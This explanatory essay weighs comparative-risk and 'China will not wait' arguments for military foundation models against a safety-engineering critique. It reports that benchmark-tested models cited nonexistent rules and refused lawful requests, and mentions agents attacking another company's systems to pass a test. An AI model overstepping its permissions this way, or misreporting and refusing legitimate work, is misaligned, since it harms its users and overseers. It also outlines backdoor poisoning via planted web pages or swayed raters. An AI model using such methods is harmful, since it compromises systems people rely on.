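# "Compared to what?" and "China will not wait": two replies to safety critiques of military foundation models

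## The safety critique of military foundation models and the two replies

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that users then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Armed forces have worked with AI since the 1960s, but until a few years ago they used narrow systems, each built for one task and trained on data from that task. More recently, they have begun putting commercial general-purpose models inside decision support systems. This software gathers satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications and turns them into recommendations for a commander, including recommended targets. A person approves or rejects each recommendation, which distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons.

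According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), a commentary on the law of war, large language models helped identify and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran. A defense company and an AI company often supply military models together. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) lists Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

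Safety engineers object that nobody has shown foundation models to be safe enough for military work. Defense officials and vendors have two replies. The first, "compared to what?", is a comparative-risk argument that an AI system should be judged against the people or software it replaces, since those fail too. The second, "China will not wait", is a competitive-necessity argument that falling behind a rival is more dangerous than fielding AI with weaker assurance.

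### Assurance, certification and thresholds

Safety engineering developed around aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose failure can kill people, and it uses some words more strictly than everyday speech does. Assurance means evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often present it as a safety case, a structured document that links each claim about the system to the evidence for it. Certification is a further step, in which an authority formally finds that the system meets the required standard. For example, an aviation regulator certifies an aircraft type by approving one design against specific airworthiness requirements.

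Both depend on someone having decided how much risk is acceptable. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or an individual will bear. A risk threshold is the level, based on that tolerance, above which someone must act to reduce the risk. Setting the tolerance is a value judgment, while determining whether a given system stays under the threshold is an engineering question.

Engineers express some thresholds as safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4 and limit how often a safety function may fail when called on. The first three columns below follow the table in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025); the last is simple arithmetic.

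| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Failures in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 100,000 to 10,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10,000 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1,000 to 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. Suppose pressure in a tank rises to a dangerous level once a year, and an automatic valve has to release it. The tank would burst once in 100 to 1,000 years with a SIL 2 valve, and once in 10,000 to 100,000 years with a SIL 4 valve. Whether a level is good enough depends on what is near the tank.

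### The critique, step by step

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. She worked on safety in nuclear, defense and aviation systems, and then at OpenAI, where she helped write its first safety frameworks. Her 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, is the fullest statement of the critique.

Khlaaf and West begin with the intended use. No vehicle is safe in general, they point out, because an aircraft and a car face different hazards and must meet different thresholds. The same should hold for a language model, which may draft a memo in one office and translate intercepted calls for a targeting cell in another. The threshold must therefore be set first, for a specific use, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies reverse this order. Google DeepMind's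 safety framework, for example, treats the safety case as a source of robustness targets, whereas in older practice the targets are set before anyone writes the case.

People who do not share AI Now's politics accept much of this. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the US government, argues that officials should accredit models for specific uses and refuse to approve any model as safe for government use in general. The commercial frameworks are also vague. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most of their thresholds are qualitative, and a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" (in a would-be weapon maker's abilities) lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently.

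Khlaaf and West also criticize the evidence that developers offer. Defense engineers divide testing into verification, which checks that a system meets its specified safety requirements, and validation, which checks that it does its job in the setting where people will use it. A general benchmark, which is a set of tasks, often puzzles or exam questions, does neither. A high score is weak evidence that a system can recognize targets in smoke or bad weather. Khlaaf and West are equally critical of red-teaming, which in the AI industry means probing a model for harmful outputs and then patching its safeguards. The nearest engineering equivalent is stress testing, where engineers push a system to the limits of its specified inputs, but they can't do this without a specified use. They add that neural networks cope badly with situations unlike their training data, which are common in war.

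Khlaaf's favorite example is an older and simpler system. In a March 2026 PBS interview, *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, she described an Air Force targeting model that its users believed to be 90% accurate but that reached only 25% in practice. The point also applies to language models, for which the first military benchmarks have begun to appear. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on scenarios drawn from military doctrine and found them better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing proportionality under uncertainty. Some cited rules that do not exist, and others refused lawful requests. *ARMOR 2025* concludes that using general models for military decision support without further controls is premature. The benchmark is closer to military work than a set of puzzles, but it tests the model without the interface, the operator or the time pressure.

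In the third step of the critique, Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers now both measure risks and decide which ones are acceptable. They take from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, the principle that technologists should measure risks but leave their acceptance to public deliberation. In the PBS interview, Khlaaf described companies that sell a system and then evaluate it themselves as "grading their own homework". Outside assessors may also leave the decision about acceptable risk to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety frameworks, defines risk tolerance in its glossary as the most risk that "an organization" will accept, with no mention of society.

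This step is weaker than the other two. The Pentagon is a customer with its own rules, and Khlaaf and West cite a military standard, MIL-STD-882, that already defines thresholds for acceptable risk. Their better complaint is that officials did not apply such standards to foundation models. Task Force Lima, which the Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate these models, looked at general capabilities, and the department then replaced it with a cell for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf and West do not propose a numerical threshold for any military use. They also concede that agreeing on tolerances can take years or decades, which is one of the second reply's premises.

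*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) makes a separate argument about the supply chain. Military and safety-critical work requires traceability, the practice of documenting every component of a system from its source, so that no one can slip a flaw in unnoticed. Commercial foundation models lack it because their developers train them on text and images from across the web and on ratings from large numbers of paid workers, and cannot account for all of either. An adversary could therefore leave a hidden trigger in the finished model by planting corrupted pages where a developer will collect them, or by influencing the people who score the model's answers. Khlaaf told PBS that, by Anthropic's own account, about 250 documents are enough to change how a model behaves. Researchers have also recovered training data and parts of a model with only ordinary access, by sending queries and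 studying the replies.

The evidence comes from attacks that researchers demonstrated, and Khlaaf and her co-authors do not report an adversary corrupting a fielded military model. The argument still matters for any comparison with people, because a corrupted base model puts the same flaw into every system built on it, whereas a bribed analyst corrupts only their own work. The shared flaw can lead to a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. A government could build a model for military use alone, from sources it can trace, but Khlaaf and her co-authors find this only a partial remedy, since such a model would still make errors and leak information through its outputs.

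### Where the models might enter nuclear command

The stakes are highest in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not address the steps leading up to that decision.

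A model could be used at several earlier points. It could help with warning analysis by sorting sensor data and identifying objects in it, help planners draft and compare courses of action, or summarize the situation for the person who has to decide. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, spoke of using AI to collect data, process it faster and share it with allies. According to Help Net Security, the Pentagon's joint command-and-control strategy also has a line of effort that brings in NC3, with AI sorting incoming information for commanders.

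A president who keeps sole authority to launch may still act on a false warning. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, in War on the Rocks, therefore proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and assess each mix of AI and older subsystems against it. Khlaaf and West ask for use-specific thresholds of this kind, but this one would be hard to apply. There are no frequency data on accidental launches, so an analyst would have to calculate the probability from the estimated failure rates of the subsystems.

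### "Compared to what?"

In interviews Khlaaf gives accuracy figures for military AI of 50%, of 30% in some conditions for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, and of 30 to 60% overall. She does not say in those interviews which tasks and test sets lie behind each figure. They look terrible beside the SIL table, where even the lowest grade allows at most one failure in ten. The comparison is loose, however, since a SIL grades a protective function such as the valve above, and picking out vehicles in a satellite image is a different sort of task. A defender of Maven can also reasonably ask how often a tired analyst gets the same image right. From that question come two arguments that people often run together. In its strongest form the first, that people err too, goes like this:

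1. If a commander does not get the AI system, human analysts will do the same task, on the same number of cases and under the same pressure.
2. Those analysts make errors at a substantial rate, and the errors do the same kind of harm.
3. In the conditions of actual use, analysts with the AI system make no more errors, and no worse ones, than analysts without it.
4. Supervisors and later checks catch the AI system's errors about as well as they catch human ones.
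5. When one of two available options does less harm, it is right to choose it, even if it misses an absolute standard.

Conclusion: a model's failure to meet the absolute standard is no sufficient reason to withhold it.

The first premise is a claim about how armies behave, which workload records can settle, and there is reason to doubt it. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by academics, cites a Georgetown University investigation of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where AI helped cut an intelligence-processing team from 2,000 people to 20. Khlaaf adds that the military hopes to use Maven to select a thousand targets in an hour. If AI lets a force strike far more targets, more civilians can die even if the error rate stays the same or falls. In a hypothetical case, a staff that vets 50 targets a day and gets one in ten wrong makes five errors,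 while one that vets 500 and gets one in twenty wrong makes 25.

Evidence for the second premise would be incident records and measured error rates on realistic tasks; consistently low human error would refute it. Testing the third requires a trial in which analysts work the same cases with and without the system in field conditions. Field data would also help if it recorded whether AI was involved, but Khlaaf told PBS that US Central Command had admitted to not knowing whether AI had recommended certain strikes. Without that information, nobody can compute separate error rates for strikes with and without AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm went up, with no evidence that the system reduced it. This counts against the claim of an improvement but does not show that Maven caused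 the rise.

The fourth premise concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other sources. Khlaaf cites decades of research on it. Experiments that plant known errors and count how many the operators catch would test the premise directly. Individual cases provide evidence both for and against it. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview from August 2026, Khlaaf recounted an Israeli case in which a language model rendered an Arabic word for "payment" as something like "payload". People were put on a target list as a result, but someone caught the error.

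The fifth premise is a principle about acceptable risk, so no experiment can establish it. The relevant evidence is whether safety standards and regulators allow such comparisons, and on what terms. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails differently from people and less predictably.

The second argument replaces the analyst with a legacy system, meaning equipment or software already in service. Much military software is old, and a critic who demands proof from the new system may be protecting a worse one:

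1. For the function in question, the real alternative to a foundation model is a particular older program.
2. That program has known faults, and it never met the standard that critics now demand.
3. The foundation model performs the same function with fewer or milder failures.
4. Swapping it in does not create new hazards in the systems around it.

Conclusion: holding only the newcomer to the full standard keeps the more dangerous system in service.

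This version is easier to test than the first, since engineers can run both programs on the same stored data. Certification files and fault reports provide evidence about the second premise, and the Air Force model that fell from 90% to 25% shows that some older systems were poor. On the third premise, Khlaaf says that commercial general models are much less accurate on military tasks than models built for those tasks. If she is right about a given function, the argument fails for that function, but her claim would need to be checked against models newer than the research she relies on.

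The fourth premise gets the least attention in public debate. An older program usually does one thing with a fixed range of inputs, and its users have had years to learn its faults. A language model accepts almost any input, and its output may feed other AI systems, in which case errors compound. If three stages are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain as a whole is right about 73% of the time. Only tests of the whole chain, with the new component in it, could provide evidence for the premise.

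### "China will not wait"

The second reply can grant everything above. A defender may accept that a model is less reliable than its predecessor and still want it in the field this year. What delay is supposed to cost is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, says AI tools turn work that took hours or days into seconds, while people keep the final decision on what to shoot. Critics do not dispute the underlying problem: Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with AI Now, itself states that human analysts cannot process the data at the speed militaries demand. The argument then runs:

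1. China is fielding comparable systems, or soon will, in the kinds of operation that would decide a conflict.
2. Such systems confer a real military advantage.
3. The assurance that critics want would take long enough to give that advantage away.
4. Systems fielded early, with weaker assurance, would work well enough to secure it.
5. The expected harm from falling behind is greater than the expected harm from the additional errors.

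Conclusion: the United States should field the systems now and improve them in use.

Evidence on the first premise would come from Chinese procurement records, exercises and deployments, not from speeches and strategy papers. Evidence on the second would come from war and from exercises against a capable opponent, though Khlaaf and West think such claims are hard to verify for any country, because AI is software and companies have a history of hiding the human labor behind it. Evidence on the third would come from program histories that show how much of a delay was due to safety testing and how much to funding, integration or changed requirements. If testing caused little of the delay, dropping it would save little time.

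Khlaaf and West mainly attack the fourth premise. They argue that weak assurance may itself put the United States behind, since unreliable and easily subverted systems lose battles. This claim can be tested against the history of weapons rushed into service. They also observe that the United States worked out its risk thresholds for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry and strict standards have coexisted before. The parallel is less close than they suggest, because the one numerical threshold they quote from that era concerns nuclear power, not weapons.

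The fifth premise compares two quantities. Let E be the additional expected deaths from weaker assurance, p how much delay raises the chance of losing a war, and L the deaths that loss would cause. The argument holds if E is smaller than p × L. If L is one million, a p of one in a thousand outweighs anything under 1,000 deaths from error. Nobody can measure p on a test range, and intelligence assessments and war games can only narrow the guess. Because L is so large, even a tiny, unprovable p is enough to justify almost any shortcut, in assurance or anything else.

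In NC3, both sides of the comparison include a possible catastrophe, because E includes the chance that a faulty warning contributes to a nuclear war. The argument therefore cannot rest only on the size of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. It would need estimates of how much delaying AI-assisted warning or planning raises the risk of defeat, and how much an unassured model raises the risk of a mistaken launch.

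## What defense officials and vendors have argued

The fullest official case for speed is a six-page AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026 by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

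That sentence is the shortest form of the competitive-necessity argument. Hegseth compares two risks without giving a figure for either. He does not estimate how often current models fail at military tasks, how long testing takes, or what harm delay has done in any earlier program. He also never names China in the unclassified text, though there is a classified annex. He writes of "adversaries" and a race, and he believes the United States is ahead, since he wants the military to "build on its lead". This does not refute his argument, because a country can lose a lead. But a few months of testing do less harm to a leader than to a country that is behind, so he would need to show how fast the lead is shrinking.

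In AI research, alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. A well-aligned model can still make ordinary mistakes, such as identifying a bus as a missile launcher. On a narrow reading, Hegseth accepts only the risk that models will behave in ways nobody intended. But the orders that follow support a wider reading, because they also affect the testing that would catch ordinary mistakes.

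### Testing, approval and waivers after January

The biggest change is in who can waive a requirement. Hegseth tells Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in statute. The board cannot waive tests required by law, but as the memo is worded it could waive the department's own directives and standards, including MIL-STD-882, the military standard that Khlaaf and West cite for its risk thresholds. Hegseth does not specify what evidence the board must see before it grants a waiver. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Michael, whose office now controls the waivers, thinks the department has historically used too little AI.

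Some of Hegseth's orders should not concern safety engineers, because they could save time without removing any safety tests. For example, he wants offices to quickly accept one another's authorizations to operate, the formal approvals that let software run on a government network. The same is true of speeding up hiring and contracting and making offices share data. However, he lists all of these with "test and evaluation and certification" and never estimates how much delay each one causes. If most of the delay comes from contracts and paperwork, the department could gain much of the speed it wants and keep the tests.

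Hegseth orders the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". This is a harder problem for assurance, because engineers have to show that the old safety case still holds each time the underlying model changes, and a month is not long for that. A defender of the rule could answer that newer models make fewer mistakes, so an old, well-tested one may be more dangerous. Hegseth does write that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", but he offers no data for this. Even if it is true on average, a new version can do worse than the old one on a given task, such as reading one type of radar image, and only a test on that task would reveal it.

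Hegseth also wants monthly figures on how fast each leading project deploys its system, and he wants future funding to depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". A critic writing in Inkstick complains that this measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That is a slight overstatement, since mission impact could include accuracy, but Hegseth does not ask for an error rate. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a budget review, which gives commanders a reason to use it whether or not it helps them.

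These orders go well beyond office software. Hegseth names seven pace-setting projects, with first demonstrations due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is for building AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth hopes another project, Open Arsenal, will turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

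Hegseth presented the strategy on 12 January at SpaceX's headquarters in Starbase, Texas. The official news story, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports his announcement that the department will treat barriers to testing, contracting, network approvals and data sharing as "operational risks", where it used to see them as a bureaucratic nuisance. The wording is ambiguous, because a barrier to testing could be a shortage of test ranges or staff, which critics would be glad to see fixed. In the memo, however, Hegseth groups testing and certification with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he regards the tests themselves as the obstacle.

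An operational risk is ordinarily the chance that a mission fails or that troops die, and commanders routinely weigh such risks against one another. Calling a testing delay an operational risk lets a commander trade it against the danger that an untested system will fail. This is reasonable in principle, since soldiers can die waiting for equipment. But the danger of failure is unknown until the system is tested, so a commander will tend to decide based on the length of the delay, which is easy to measure.

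Hegseth gave his reasons in the same speech, again without figures. *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy* (Bluey, 2026) quotes him as saying of the present threats that "we are playing a dangerous game". *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that he also blamed the defense industry for a "risk-averse culture". He then redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs securely and within the law. In the memo, the concern about objectivity is about ideological "tuning" of models, and a politically neutral model can still misidentify a truck. A demand for truthfulness could, however, become an accuracy standard.

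The services have since adopted the same trade-off. The Decoder describes a later strategy for putting language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine Corps expeditionary units, where they would have to work even when an enemy jams communications. The strategy repeats the January sentence about imperfect alignment. It also proposes an "AI War Council" that would approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance.

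### "Unilateral disarmament"

In the Starbase speech, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley the department's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley answered calls for a slowdown at a Punchbowl News event on 23 September 2026, hours before Chinese president Xi Jinping was due in the United States. He acknowledged that integrating any technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

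The proposals Stanley was rejecting differ from what safety engineers ask for. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had written on 12 September that the industry must improve its models more slowly. On the day of Stanley's remarks, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced development until safeguards exist. Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. Disarming means giving up existing weapons, but under Amodei's proposal the Pentagon would keep every model it has and wait longer for better ones. An agreement between Trump and Xi would not be unilateral. Stanley's phrase about unilateral disarmament fits the Sanders bill better, because the bill would bind American companies whatever China did.

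The argument that China will not wait applies least well to Khlaaf and West's position. The Pentagon could test each model against the use-specific thresholds they ask for while American laboratories kept developing models as fast as they liked. China might still gain something if the tests took long enough, but to show that, Stanley would have to say which uses he has in mind and how long their tests would take.

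Stanley, like Hegseth, believes that the United States leads, and he told the audience that the American technology sector will stay ahead. He said that up to two million people a week now use GenAI.mil, the department's website for commercial AI models, whereas perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before it opened. The department has about three million military and civilian personnel, so up to two in three use the site each week. These figures show that the department can adopt a tool quickly, but not whether the tool's answers were right. Stanley does not sell the product, but his office has to report on adoption, so the figures were in effect a measure of his own performance.

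Vendors make the competitive argument too. In Fox Business' *America needs AI manufacturing speed to prevent global conflict and outpace adversaries*, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs the Maven targeting platform, argues that AI in factories will help rebuild American industry. His argument is about production capacity, and a model that plans a factory's work needs quite different evidence from one that helps pick targets.

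### Palantir's figures for the Iran campaign

Sankar has given the most specific numbers on either side of the debate. In March 2026, in a clip included in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he compared the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning for about a thousand targets in Iraq, while one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. He concluded that Palantir was making American service members "50 times more productive than the adversary".

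In October he told CBS News that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. The last column below is calculated from his figures, counting six months as 26 weeks and a working week as 40 hours.

| Sankar's statement | Work before | Work with AI | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 50 to 100 people, six months, about 1,000 targets | One person, two weeks, about 2,000 targets | 1,300 to 2,600 times per target |
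| October 2026 | 50 people, two weeks | One person, four hours | About 1,000 times |

Neither result is close to 50. The phrase "than the adversary" also doesn't match Sankar's numbers, which compare American planners in 2026 with American planners in 2003 and include nothing about Iranian planners. He may have been speaking loosely in a television interview, or the October tasks may be different. Outsiders cannot check any of the three ratios without a description of what the people did in each case. Sankar also has an obvious interest in large ratios, because Palantir sells Maven.

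If the March figure is accurate, one person working twelve hours a day for two weeks would have 168 hours, or about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets. Sankar was describing planning, not final approval, and other staff may have checked the targets before and afterwards. Still, five minutes is little time to notice that a building in an old satellite image is now used for something else. The more targets each person handles, the more the safety of the strike depends on checks elsewhere in the process, which Sankar's ratios don't cover.

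His figures also weaken the first premise of the argument from human error, that analysts without AI would handle just as many cases. In an interview for Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Sankar presented the larger number of cases as the achievement. He said American forces had carried out 2,000 strikes in 48 hours, and more than twice as many per day as in earlier conflicts of this scale. His one claim about quality was that planners can now draft 30 versions of a plan instead of one, and so arrive at a better plan. That is plausible, and independent judges could test it by scoring plans made with and without the software.

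The official statistics are of the same type. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that people in the department used 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word) and that Maven helped plan and coordinate 13,000 airstrikes. Both numbers measure volume. Admiral Cooper also makes a claim about quality. In NDTV's *Software That Rained Death On Iran*, he says that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He supports "faster" by saying that software sifts the data in seconds, but gives no reason to believe "smarter". Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC that America now fights "with great precision" and at very low cost "to us in terms of lives and casualties", as Asianet Newsable reports. Karp also sells the product, and his casualty measure leaves out everyone on the other side, including civilians.

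It is also unclear how much of any gain comes from foundation models. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Palantir lists six basic capabilities for the platform, including generative AI and computer vision, which picks out objects in images. In public demonstrations, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Much of the saving may come from putting these steps on one screen and using older software for the arithmetic. In that case, the Iran figures are evidence for good software integration but provide little evidence on whether the system should include a language model.

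### Who says that people err?

Sankar comes closest to asking "compared to what?" outright. When Fox News asked him about the strike on a girls' school in Minab, he deferred to the Pentagon's investigation, then said that only 6% of bombs in the Second World War hit their targets and that the bombardment in preparation for the Normandy landings killed 50,000 French civilians. He speculated that the investigation would show that more sophisticated technology prevents such harm.

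The 1944 baseline is a poor one because a commander without Maven in 2026 would still have guided weapons, satellites and trained analysts. The 6% figure also measures how often bombs landed where the crew aimed them, while targeting software mostly affects where they aim, and a guided bomb that lands where it was aimed can still hit the wrong building. A fair comparison would be with an analyst today who has the same images and weapons but not the AI. Sankar gave no error rate for such an analyst or for one who uses Maven.

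In October he told CBS News that "the likely cause is human error" in the Minab case, and said Bloomberg was wrong to report that staff had relied too heavily on Maven. He also warned that people should wait for the final investigation. Even if he is right, human error would not by itself support the comparative argument, which depends on whether people make fewer mistakes with the system than without it. An operator who approves a bad recommendation has made a human error, and the system has contributed to it. Palantir's response seems to reflect this. Sankar said that the company afterwards built additional AI to double-check more of the work outside the part of the process it owns. The new checks will be worth having if they catch mistakes that the staff missed, which Palantir could measure by planting known errors.

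Sankar reasons the same way about a case that involves no soldiers. In the 11 October interview reproduced in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he argued that people are in control of AI and cited the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. He first blamed human error, because people had left the agents with access to the internet. But he also called the model "a defective product" and held the AI companies liable. The two judgments are compatible, because a badly configured test and a model that will attack another company to pass it are both faults.

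In that interview he also argued that regulators should regulate applications of AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicine, and that companies must remain responsible for designing safe products. Safety engineers could agree with both points. He said that Palantir's entire business is deploying models safely "in specific use cases". Khlaaf and West also want evidence for each specific use, but they disagree with him about who should check it and whether a system can be deployed before the check is finished. The FDA requires proof of safety and effectiveness before a new drug goes on sale.

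Some of Maven's early supporters pointed more directly to human error. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told Democracy Now! that one of them had told her the United States regularly makes mistakes in war. A colonel who led the project persuaded the leaders of Clarifai, a start-up that worked on it, that AI would help people fight more precisely. Not all of these men had a commercial motive, and Manson describes many of them as burdened by earlier wars.

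Manson's account of the software is mixed. In one early case the algorithms could not tell a weapon on someone's shoulder, which can be as small as three pixels, from a grocery basket. Practiced drone screeners could do this by eye. Microsoft, which was building the algorithm, reduced the categories to "people" and "vehicles", which did not help troops distinguish men, women and children. Manson warns that this early failure does not represent today's algorithms. They improved after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by her account the American effort found Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. In one instance the Ukrainians hit a launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had pointed it out. The Americans may also have had better sensors, so this is not a clean comparison of software with analysts.

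### Anthropic's objection and the Pentagon's answer

Anthropic has argued that current AI models, including its own, are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. These weapons were one of the uses in dispute when the Pentagon sought a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Amodei said that he could not agree to this "in good conscience" (Fortune, 2026). A seller who admits a defect is more believable than one who denies it, because the admission can cost money. But Anthropic may gain a reputation for caution, so it is not wholly disinterested. Its objection was also narrow, since Claude was already part of the Pentagon's targeting work, with people approving the strikes.

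The Pentagon responded by asserting its authority over how it uses AI. In the January memo, Hegseth had already ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, and that the department use models free of company policies that limit lawful military applications. At Starbase, he said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". When Anthropic would not agree, the government threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems, and made a deal with OpenAI for classified missions.

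This does not answer the reliability argument, since a use can be lawful in general while a particular model is unfit for it. But the Pentagon's position has some merit. Khlaaf and West themselves object to AI companies deciding which risks are acceptable, and an elected government has a better claim to that decision than Amodei does. If the department makes the decision, though, it also has a duty to find out how reliable the model is, and Hegseth's orders make it easier to waive the testing that would show this.

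Anthropic took the government to court, where a judge can decide whether officials treated the company lawfully but not how often a model picks the wrong target. Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reported on 13 October, in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, that Sankar said the replacement had already happened and had no operational impact.

Sankar's description of the change as painless is odd, because according to Fortune, the Pentagon had confirmed that Claude was key to its preparations for the strike on Iran. He has an interest in saying so, since Palantir's customers need to trust that its platform works with any model. If he is right, the competitive argument loses some force for any single model, since the military could hold one back for further tests and use another. A defender would reply that the replacement was presumably another advanced model, so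 the episode does not show what would happen if the military did without such models altogether. Either way, the Pentagon needs fresh evidence for the new model, because tests of Claude do not carry over to it.

### Strategic Command

The official case for AI in nuclear forces is narrower. General Cotton's remarks about collecting, processing and sharing data concerned how much information a staff can handle in the time it has. He did not claim that a model makes fewer mistakes than a warning officer, and his argument did not depend on a rival's progress. He gave no performance data.

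Hegseth's January memo gave the head of each combatant command, including Strategic Command, 30 days to name an official in charge of integrating AI and to propose at least three projects. The unclassified text does not exempt nuclear command, although the classified annex may. On this wording, the Barrier Removal Board could waive any safeguard for nuclear systems that exists only as department policy. Manson reports that Maven has more than 25,000 accounts, with some in every combatant command. Strategic Command's staff therefore already have access to the software, although an account on a planning platform is very different from a role in missile warning.

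## What safety standards accept as a comparison

Safety engineers also ask "compared to what?" Regulators judge railways, industrial plants and self-driving vehicles partly by comparing them with the systems they replace or with dangers the public already lives with, so the comparative-risk argument is reasonable in principle. But engineers attach conditions to these comparisons, and the officials and vendors quoted so far rarely meet them.

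### At least as good as the old system

The closest match in regulation to the comparative-risk argument is a French railway rule known as GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or "at least equivalent overall"). A decree of May 2003 made it binding on urban guided transport, such as metros and trams. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical office for such transport, traces the present rule to a decree of 2017. That rule requires a new line to be at least as safe as existing systems that provide a comparable service. Because safety is compared overall, a driverless train might be slightly worse at handling a passenger caught in a door if it is better at keeping its distance from the train ahead.

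A new line has to be at least as safe as the current service, not safe in some absolute sense. Defenders of the Pentagon's approach will welcome that, but the baseline rises as the service improves. A French government report published by Vie publique puts a rail passenger's chance of dying on a journey at about 1 in 5 million in 1951 and 1 in 100 million in 1997, and argues that the railways must at least keep the later level. A new line only as safe as the trains of 1951 would carry 20 times the 1997 risk. Sankar's comparison of today's targeting with the bombing of 1944 also uses an outdated baseline.

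For some demonstrations, an earlier STRMTG guide requires an approved outside body to assess the builder's method and state inspectors to formally approve it. The guide also allows engineers to apply the principle to a complete transport system, a subsystem or a single component. In November 2025 STRMTG updated its guidance on automated road transport, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), so the principle now covers vehicles driven by software.

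German railway engineers developed a different rule, minimum endogenous mortality. They start from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which in rich countries is older children, and require that a new system not raise it significantly. If that group died at a rate of 2 in 10,000 a year, and engineers let any one system add a twentieth of that, the limit would be 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Because the comparison is with this death rate and not with the old train, a new train must meet the limit even if the old one was more dangerous.

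A third rule, common in Britain, is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Khlaaf and West describe the aim of safety engineering in much the same terms. The designer compares a design with the next safer version and may stop only when a further improvement would cost far more than it is worth. A program that outperformed a human analyst would still fail this rule if a cheap fix remained. For example, if a targeting program displayed satellite images without their dates, and a programmer could add them in a week, the developer would have to add them even if the program already made fewer errors than the staff it replaced.

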